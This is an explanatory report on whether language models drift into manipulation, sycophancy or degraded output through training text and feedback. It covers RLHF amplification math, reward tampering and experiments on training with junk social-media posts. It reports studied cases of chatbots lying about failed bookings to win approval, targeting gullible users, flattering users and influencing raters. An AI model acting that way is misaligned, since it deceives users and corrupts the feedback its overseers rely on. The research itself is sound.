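# Do AI models drift into manipulation or degenerate behaviour from human text and feedback?

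## How human words and ratings reach a model, and what drift means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People shape these models by writing much of the text the models learn from and by rating the models' answers. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour that nobody chose. One worry is that models will drift into manipulation, which is roughly influencing people without their knowledge. The other is that they will drift into degenerate behaviour, meaning output that has lost quality or variety through skipped reasoning, verbal tics, repetition or sameness.

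Whether human text or ratings cause a model to drift into manipulation or degenerate behaviour depends on where each enters the model and what it can change there.

### From raw text to assistant

The K2-Horizon family is good to study because its makers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the data, the code and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at successive points in training. The largest of the six models has about 375 billion weights, the numbers that training changes and that determine which word the model predicts.

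In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that its largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. No one grades the text or the predictions, and the model learns to predict a forum quarrel, a sales pitch and a chemistry textbook in the same way.

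The term "human text" is loose, because models also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. The K2 corpus contains about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic data alongside licensed collections, physical texts and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It gives the total only as more than 10 trillion text tokens. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by an Irish research group, found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls, so outsiders don't know what share of the training text is forum quarrels.

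After pretraining, the K2 team kept training the model to predict the next word, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text: long documents, worked reasoning, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team calls this mid-training. A developer can also give a finished model more next-word training on new text, which is called continual pretraining. In both cases, training on the text changes the model's weights, as it does in pretraining.

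Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual order. First, the model trains on examples of good responses to instructions. Next, annotators compare answers and pick the more helpful or accurate one, which takes less work than writing a full answer. A separate network, called a reward model, trains on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which answer people would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using the comparisons themselves. A model's base policy is the distribution of answers it gives before a round of reward training.

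The largest K2 model was trained differently. Its reward training came before the last round of example answers, and a verifier scored whether the model had succeeded at a task, sometimes in conversation with a simulated user. Reward training does not have to use human approval, and companies choose how much of it to combine with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the considerations behind its reward signals.

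Approval comes from paid annotators and from ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, hires crowd workers to choose the answers they prefer. Users give feedback through buttons such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. This feedback costs the company nothing, but it carries more risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's own messages, however, give it clues about that user. Feedback is gameable when a model can win approval by harmful or deceptive means, and some people's feedback is more gameable than others'.

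People's conversations with a deployed model can be used to train later versions. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported that many AI companies say they train on users' conversations. Anthropic's summary says the company may use chats when a user sends feedback or otherwise permits it.

### Weights and context

An ordinary chatbot's weights don't change while a person is chatting with it, though. A thumbs-down has no effect on the model until somebody runs another round of training. The context, which is the text the model takes in with each request, does change during a chat. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the conversation), the conversation so far, any web pages or posts that the software has fetched, and notes that a memory feature has saved from earlier chats.

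Context can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Repairs can likewise change either the context or the model itself. When an update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, then restored the earlier version of the model over about 24 hours.

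Memory lasts beyond a single conversation, so it looks like learning to the user, but it works by adding notes from earlier conversations to the context of new ones. Deleting the notes should therefore remove the effect. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

### Four things people call drift

The same word covers changes with quite different causes.

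A model can change during training, which researchers detect by comparing checkpoints. The K2 team found two examples of degenerate behaviour. Long training on extended tasks made the small models prone to repetitive loops. To counter this, the team added a short stage of training on preference pairs drawn from the models' own looping outputs. In the smallest model, reward training on mathematics caused entropy collapse, in which the probabilities concentrated on a few continuations and the outputs lost their variety. The team worked around this by alternating mathematics with coding.

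Customers notice changes between released versions, since they never use the checkpoints in between. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how goblins became more common in models' metaphors from one release to the next. Such comparisons are easy to misread because two releases may differ in their weights, system prompts and memory features at once. A complaint that "the model has changed" does not show which of these is responsible.

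A model's behaviour can also change within one conversation. Researchers call this persona drift, where a persona is the character a model plays, with its typical tone, values and habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the model LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that coding and other bounded tasks kept models in their usual assistant character, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own workings pulled them out of it. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a new chat starts from the default persona again.

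Copying from live context differs from the other routes because the model itself doesn't change, so strictly speaking it isn't drift. For example, a bot on a social network might fetch recent posts before it replies. If one of those posts contains a slur, the bot may repeat it in its first answer, even though neither training on the posts nor a long conversation has changed its behaviour. You can't tell from a screenshot whether the slur came from the posts or from hostility in the weights. A tester can find out by sending the same request many times without the posts and checking whether the slur ever reappears.

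### What counts as manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, even for manipulation between humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets out four criteria that a definition can draw on.

The first is incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its error score, during training. An incentive alone doesn't prove that the system will learn the behaviour, because training may never produce it. Looking only at the reward can also miss causes in the data, since a model may imitate manipulative web text without ever having been rewarded for influencing a reader.

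In their usage, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. The criterion is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, but researchers have no settled way to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when they agree to it and coercion when they do not.

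Harm is the hardest to assess, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and then judging which changes are bad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes this easier by separating harm in process from harm in outcome. Manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it gets around a person's reasoning. It is also harmful in outcome if it works and the resulting belief or action goes against that person's interests.

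Manipulation is hidden influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually against their interests. Incentive and intent help explain how a model came to manipulate, but the definition should not require either. Requiring a reward for influence would exclude manipulation a model learned by imitation, and requiring intent would leave most cases undecidable. Carroll and colleagues fairly object that, without intent, a random accident during training could count as manipulation. Requiring a recurring pattern answers most of that objection.

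Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. Manipulation can also use true information, as when someone keeps a person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes, an example from Carroll and colleagues.

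Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from human flattery, which is a deliberate bid for advantage, and from hallucination, which is output with no basis in fact. A sycophantic answer may be accurate, but it is oriented towards pleasing the user. This suggests testing for sycophancy by stating the opposite opinion and asking again. If the answer changes to match the new opinion, it is probably sycophantic, while a mistake that remains is plain error.

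### Three cases

A user describes a plan to put all their savings into a shop that has no likely customers, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. If raters like praise, training gave the model an incentive to answer this way. The user takes the praise as honest and may lose the savings. This is sycophancy, but whether it is also manipulation depends on the model's reasoning and goals, which the user can't see. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, counts sycophancy as manipulation in two situations. In the first, the model's private reasoning recognises that the user is wrong but its answer agrees anyway. In the second, the model uses lavish praise to build false trust in pursuit of a preset goal. A chatbot that praises the shop to sell its owner a business course is therefore manipulating. If it has no such goal and its reasoning never registered the lack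 of customers, its praise is bad advice but not manipulation under this definition.

The second case comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues. A user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and the chatbot reports success. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it had an incentive to lie. The lie is covert and could leave a traveller without a seat. This is deception, and therefore manipulation, whatever one decides about the chatbot's intent. Williams and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its intent. Some of their chatbots instead asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question need not contain a false statement, but it is still manipulation because it steers the user away from the booking while concealing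 why.

OpenAI traced the goblin habit to an incentive as well, a reward for a playful style that happened to score creature metaphors highly. But readers can see the word, it doesn't steer them towards anything, and the harm is mostly irritation. The habit is therefore a verbal tic, a form of degenerate behaviour rather than manipulation. The case is useful mainly because it shows how little an incentive does to establish manipulation when the other criteria aren't met.

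### Two claims to test

Carroll and colleagues name two ways a system could learn to manipulate without its designers intending it, and broader concerns about drift fall into the same two categories.

One claim is that models imitate the worst of their training text. If so, a model that has had only next-word training should already behave badly, and how often it does so should rise or fall with the amount of bad text in the corpus. But next-word training favours whatever fits the surrounding text, good or bad. A model trained on all kinds of text should therefore be able to produce hostility when the context calls for it. The claim that it drifts into hostility without such a context is stronger and needs separate evidence.

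The other claim is that models learn whatever wins approval. If so, bad behaviour should grow during reward training and follow the tastes and blind spots of whoever gives the ratings. The claim doesn't imply that the result is always bad, since raters who can see the failed booking and mark down the lie would be teaching honesty.

The effects of human text and human ratings are hard to separate in a finished model. Reward training works on answers that the base policy already produces at least occasionally, so it often strengthens something the model first learned from text. Williams and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from reward training and how much from pretraining data. A habit that began with a reward can also reach a later model through text. OpenAI found mentions of goblins, one such habit, in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. To attribute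 a behaviour to either text or ratings, an experimenter has to hold the other fixed.

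## Why rewarding approval can teach agreement and manipulation

In theory, it is easy to study the effect of feedback while holding the effect of human text fixed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) take the model before reward training as given, whatever text produced it, and calculate how rewarding human approval changes the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward training on human ratings.

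### How a reward tilts the answers

The calculation starts with a rater choosing between two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives each answer a score r and assumes that only the difference between the scores affects the choice:

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 0.2 gives it a 55% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices.

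The next step adjusts the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. In symbols, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without that penalty, the model would put all its probability on its highest-scoring answers. The number β sets how hard training pushes: a large β makes the penalty cheap. This problem has an exact solution, which holds for each prompt:

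new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training therefore shifts the base policy towards high-scoring answers by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose a user says they think muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks if that's true. The base policy endorses this false belief in 30% of its answers. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correcting answer 0.8. At β = 2, an agreeing answer gets a weight of e^2, about 7.4, and a correcting one e^1.6, about 5.0. The share of answers that agree is then (0.3 × 7.4) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7 × 5.0), or about 39%. At β = 5 it reaches about 54%, so most answers endorse the myth, even though a score difference of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer only 55% of the time.

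Shapira and colleagues' central theorem generalises this beyond sycophancy to any behaviour, such as using goblin metaphors. The change that training causes in a behaviour equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the behaviour and the weight e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise together, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it carry more weight on average than the answers that don't.

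For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change is a product:

share of answers with it × share without it × difference in average weight / Z

The first two factors multiply to 0.21 when the base policy agrees 30% of the time, but to about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. With the same scores and β = 5, a model that starts at 1% ends at about 2.7%. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer produces few agreeing answers for the reward to strengthen.

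That protection is limited, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in both cases, about 2.7. At β = 25, the model that began at 1% would agree about 60% of the time. Five rounds at β = 5 would have the same effect if each round started from the previous round's model and the scores stayed the same. So being sure of the facts slows the shift towards agreement, but enough training may still make agreement common.

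When training is weak (β is small), the theorem implies that agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and shrinks if they score lower. The change is roughly β × 0.21 × the gap in average reward. In the example at β = 2, this gives 8.4 percentage points, compared with an exact change of 9.

Strong training can break this rule because it favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 1% of correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement rises from 30% to about 39% at β = 2, then falls below 10% at β = 3 as the high-scoring corrections become more common. The reverse can also happen, because a reward model that is sensible on average may still score a few flattering answers very highly, and strong training will make those answers more common.

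A company can also use a reward model without changing any weights, through best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method: the change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. In the muscle example, picking the best of four answers gives an agreeing one whenever at least one of the four agrees, which happens 76% of the time. For the model that starts at 1%, this happens about 4% of the time with four answers and 15% with sixteen. Only the ranking matters, so a score gap of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.2. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which makes the effect milder.

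### From raters' tastes to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one. If a proof checker or a software test rewards false answers over true ones, somebody specified the reward badly. If the reward comes from human comparisons, the gap reflects what the raters chose.

Shapira and colleagues compare pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that they pick it and the chance that they don't. They then average the log-odds over all pairs. This average equals the reward gap if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has enough data and capacity to fit them. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every pair, the gap is 0.2, as in the example.

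Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training on their preferences won't necessarily increase it. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they lose 999 times in 1,000. Raters still pick agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are negative, so the average reward favours correction. Very weak training would then reduce agreement slightly. Somewhat stronger training would increase it, because the terrible answers would soon disappear, leaving the mildly popular ones.

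Real preferences may not fit the formula. People can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Another theorem covers such cases by subtracting an allowance for the reward model's errors. If every probability lies between 10% and 90%, for example, a rater bias of 0.2 guarantees a positive gap only when the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average, which is a demanding standard. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias is clearly positive but the best-fitting reward still slightly favours correction. Biased raters therefore make a biased reward likely but not certain.

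Raters may favour an answer that agrees with a false belief because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the belief, or because they share the belief and think the answer is true. The second explanation leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as when a user gives a thumbs-up. They don't test the conjecture, but it would be worth testing because switching to independent raters is fairly cheap. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the bias during training, though it would leave the raters' preferences unchanged.

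### How often the gap occurs, and how much it matters

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. The user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model generate 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user and half with instructions to stick to the facts. Three public reward models scored the answers. Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that didn't on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

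So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, where the theory predicts that optimisation should make a model more truthful. In a second experiment, as predicted, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic as N grew on the prompts with a positive gap, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with rewards was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from, though only one pair of models was compared.

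The 30–40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have scored that style instead of the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement is also hardly a failure on some of their prompts, such as those in which the user suggests the right answer and one that asks for the model's favourite colour. The reward models are small, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, while companies often use much larger ones.

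*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model stops preferring the right answer once the user suggests a wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model with 8 billion weights, did so in 11.7% to 51.0% of cases across four sets of questions. For a DeBERTa model the range was 55.3% to 86.9%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Shapira and colleagues' figure, but they make it hard to dismiss the gap as an artefact of style. The results also suggest that size helps. In the Skywork-Qwen family, an 8-billion-weight model switched less often than a 0.6-billion-weight one on all four sets. Shapira and colleagues saw little difference between large and small reward models, but theirs came from different families.

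None of this shows how much sycophancy a real training run adds. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and exact optimisation. Actual runs stop early, adjust weights that all prompts share, and often combine approval with rewards for correctness. Outsiders rarely know how strongly a company optimised for approval, so they can't put a value of β into the formula to calculate the result.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge scored answers using rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. Another AI model wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they trained other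 copies of the small model on rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value.

After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind of rubric wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for the opposite kind. As the theory predicts, the gap grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. But three points is a small effect, particularly since the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The researchers also found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three sets of human comparisons.

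A jump from 30% to 54% therefore seems to come from unusually strong or repeated pressure, or from a larger reward gap than most data contains. But a 1,000-step run on a small model can't rule out bigger effects in commercial training.

### When the prompt describes the user

The formulas apply to each prompt separately. The prompt here means the whole context, which may include a profile of the user, so two people who ask the same question may give the model different prompts, each with its own reward gap.

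In the muscle question at β = 5, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 54% for users who reward agreement and whose messages suggest that they enjoy being told they are right. For users who mark down agreement with a false belief by the same 0.2, the rate falls to about 14%. If 2% of users are the first kind and the rest are the second, the overall rate also falls to about 14%. A test that averaged over all users would show a large improvement while the most vulnerable people were getting worse advice than before. Williams and colleagues observed this kind of targeting in simulations where 2% of users were gameable.

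A model can learn to treat gullible users differently only if the context contains clues to how the user will respond and the reward differs between users. Even then, a real network may not separate users as neatly as the formula does, because it uses the same weights for everyone. Agreement learned from gullible users could carry over to conversations with other users, or honesty learned from the others could carry over to conversations with gullible users.

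Existing models do respond to such clues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions written to lead them to agree with particular invented people, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. With the matching profile, the models wrongly agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% with users who seemed open to it.

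We would expect this pattern if models had learned to please their raters. But the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether the models learned this from rewards. They could have learned it from text, since people also tend to humour those who dislike being contradicted.

### The gain from influencing whoever approves

In the cases so far, the model adapts to raters whose tastes stay the same. But a system can also earn approval by changing the raters or what they see.

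*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument precise. It defines an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. So a system that can interfere with the source of its reward has an instrumental goal to do so if that would increase the reward it observes, even without malice or a desire for power.

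The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area but is at first mistakenly rewarded for rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also step on tiles that change which objects earn reward. It gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds count and then collecting them all. In a second version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and is rewarded for them as if they were real.

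Human approval is open to both kinds of interference. A chatbot can change what gets rewarded by persuading someone to want what is easy to supply. It can also falsify the information on which the person bases their approval, for example by reporting a failed booking as a success.

Everitt and colleagues analyse diagrams of which variables can affect which others. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the rater's opinions to the reward, the agent has no incentive to influence those opinions. If such a path exists, the agent may have that incentive, but the diagram alone can't show that it does. They also note that systems at the time (the paper was last revised in 2021) mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

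When the ratings arrive also matters. The analysis concerns agents that act in the same environment that computes their reward. A chatbot training against a finished reward model can't change anyone's mind, because the scores already exist, so it can only exploit weaknesses in them. It gets a chance to influence people when they rate its live conversations and the company trains on those ratings.

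Still, a finished reward model doesn't fully remove the problem, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare standard RLHF to rewarding a system according to the person's final opinion. On that reading, flattery, an air of authority and withholding information all raise the score if they improve the person's opinion before the rating, and a reward model trained on those scores can learn to reward them.

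### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises, none of which is guaranteed to hold. Raters must be open to influence, the model must learn during training how to influence them, and the reward must cover a long enough period for that influence to increase the reward.

Ordinary human experience supports the first premise. Williams and colleagues point out that people like to have their views confirmed and often rate advice before its consequences appear. Users also can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf, and a few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The calculation with 2% of users shows that only some users need to be influenceable, provided the model can identify them.

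Training is less certain to discover a high-scoring behaviour in the first place. In the covariance theorem, a behaviour that the base policy never shows stays at zero frequency, however well it would have scored. Williams and colleagues accordingly say that it was "not a given" that their chatbots would learn to game feedback. They started from a model whose safety training had left its answers almost entirely unproblematic, and their method found better-scoring answers only through random sampling. The method still found such answers within a few rounds.

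*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) offers useful terms for this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance, though it can stay hidden for a long time. The incentive is revealed if the training method would let a capable enough learner pick it up, and pursued if the learner does.

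In one test, a program played repeated rounds against its own past choices. Defecting earned more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward. Programs trained only on the immediate reward defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many programs began giving up immediate reward for later gains, although the reward hadn't changed. A company that trains several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users return to most may be running a similar outer loop, even if it trains each version only on single answers.

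The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Readers' interests changed faster and further with the outer loop, but only for recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. This suggests that weak learners can fail to exploit an incentive that stronger ones exploit. In this toy simulation, showing people an article always increased their interest in the topic, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a recommender could change real readers' interests.

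The third premise concerns the horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes his first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points. After that he wants more, and each one earns the system 100. Converting Bob therefore lowers the total reward over one step but raises it over three or more. They prove a general version for permanent changes of taste. If the best average reward after the change exceeds anything the system could achieve without it, influencing the user becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough.

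Their example also shows why it is hard to say which outcome is right. The original Bob wants no conspiracy videos, even if he would later come to like them, while the converted Bob always wants them. No policy is best by both standards, and adding up Bob's satisfaction at each moment favours the preferences that the system itself created.

Short horizons remove only the slow kinds of influence. Clickbait is rewarded within a single step, but the harm comes later, when readers stop trusting the recommendations, so a short horizon leaves it out. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Flattery can likewise win a thumbs-up in one message, so training on ratings of single answers should teach flattery more readily than gradually making users dependent. Rewarding a chatbot for whether its users are still there next month would encourage the slower strategy, although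 it might also penalise flattery that users eventually tire of.

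## Experiments on what a model takes from human text

Researchers test whether models imitate the worst of their training text by training copies of the same model on different text and then giving every copy the same post-training.

### Training on viral posts

"Brain rot" is slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in language models by giving four finished chat models more next-word training on posts from Twitter (now X). The models were small. The largest was Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, and the other three were Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion.

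The researchers defined junk in two ways. Engagement junk consisted of posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They compared it with posts over 100 tokens long that got no reactions. For content junk, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted posts using a rubric that counted clickbait, conspiracy theories and showing off as junk, and thoughtful or well-sourced posts as high quality. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of what the largest K2 model saw in pretraining. Further next-word training tends to make a model worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained every model on 5,000 examples of following them.

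Llama 3 got worse as the share of engagement junk rose. Its score with step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, fell from 72.1% after training only on control posts to 69.3% with half junk, 64.1% with 80% junk, and 57.2% with only junk. RULER, which tests how well models use long texts, includes a task of picking out the most common words. Llama 3's score on that task fell from 83.7 to 52.3.

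A decline that grows with the share of junk posts is good evidence that the posts caused it, but Llama 3 was the most sensitive of the four models. On the same science questions, the Qwen models scored 4 to 7 points lower after training only on engagement junk than after training on control posts. Content junk also did less damage than engagement junk. Llama 3 scored 76.6% after training only on high-quality posts and 77.6% when 80% of the posts were content junk. Its score fell only when all the posts were junk, to 67.7%.

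The size of the effect also depends on what the junk is compared with. Xing and colleagues later also trained Llama 3 on randomly chosen posts and on C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages.

| Further training text | Science questions with reasoning (%) | Long-text tasks (RULER) | Risk score on harmful requests (AdvBench; higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
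| Control posts (long, ignored) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Engagement junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the model's score on the science questions by 10.6 points, over half of the 20 points it lost with junk. The junk did 9.4 points more damage than web pages and 14.9 points more than the control posts. A 9.4-point difference is still large for so little text. On the long-text tests, even random posts did far more harm than web pages, so the problem there seems to extend to Twitter posts in general. In an earlier submission, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, the control posts could have up to 500 reactions. The control model in that version scored 74.9% on the science questions, so the same junk appeared to do nearly 3 points more damage.

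The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers multiplied it by ten, Llama 3's long-text score fell to 11.6 with junk and 40.3 with control posts. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 87.6 with junk and 91.9 with control posts. A developer who trains a model on social media posts at a low learning rate should therefore expect much less damage than in the main experiments. Larger models may still be vulnerable. A 70-billion-weight Llama 3 lost 5 points on the science questions (without step-by-step reasoning) after training on junk. The researchers compared it only with its own earlier score, so some of that loss could be an ordinary effect of further training.

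It isn't clear what in the posts causes the harm. Choosing posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, and choosing them by length alone lowered it by 10. The training text doesn't include the number of likes, so the effect must come from how popular posts are written. The engagement junk was angrier and more negative than the control posts, but nobody has tested whether that's the cause. Repetition probably isn't the cause, because the control posts contained more duplicates.

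### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

The most common fault in the wrong answers was missing reasoning, which the prompt had asked for. The control model often left it out too, but training on junk made this more common. Training on short posts explains only part of the change. A model trained on posts chosen only for being short got 402 of 1,172 science questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of those answers. The engagement-junk model got 501 wrong and gave no reasoning in 75% of them.

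This could be a superficial habit, since a model trained on tweets may simply learn to be brief. Xing and colleagues tested this by having the junk-trained model revise its answers in response to criticism. It made even more mistakes when it criticised itself, but after six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. The researchers conclude that the damage is not limited to format. They may be right, but GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much ability the damaged model had left.

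More training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers raised the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on the long-text tasks. Further training on clean web pages helped less. But commercial post-training is far larger, so these results don't show that the damage would survive it. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the study yet.

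### What a psychopathy score measures

The study's most alarming result comes from TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test, reproduces one of its psychopathy questions. In it, a user asks whether it's okay to destroy Fatme's business as payback for damage to their own. Two of the four answers suggest something peaceful, such as talking to Fatme, and the other two suggest hacking and spreading rumours. A model's score for a trait is the percentage of questions on which it picks an answer that shows that trait.

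Llama 3 scored 2.2 for psychopathy before the extra training and 75.7 after training only on engagement junk. But it scored 39.7 after training on the control posts, which were long and had no likes, so about half of the rise wasn't due to junk. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk in the training data. It was 39.3 at 20% junk, 29.4 at 50% and 74.1 at 80%.

The content-junk scores are even harder to read as a dose response. As the share of junk rose from none to all, the psychopathy score went from 25.8 to 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1, so it was lowest at 80% junk. The narcissism score was lower after every mixture than before the training. The large jump in psychopathy appeared only in Llama 3. After training on pure engagement junk, the two larger Qwen models scored 1.1 and 2.1 for psychopathy, and one of them had scored 21.5 before any extra training.

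Xing and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that it asks for decisions in concrete situations. This is better than asking a model whether it is callous, since it can give any description of itself. They add that TRAIT's developers found its results robust to changes in the prompt. But choosing "spread rumours" from a list is very different from manipulating a user, and the study includes no conversations in which the model could have done so.

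Some of the rise could also come from models getting worse at telling the answers apart. Two of the four answers show the trait, so a model that guesses at random would score about 50, and a shift towards guessing could explain a rise from 2.2 to 39.7. Guessing can't explain a score of 75.7, so the junk did push this one model towards answers that show the trait.

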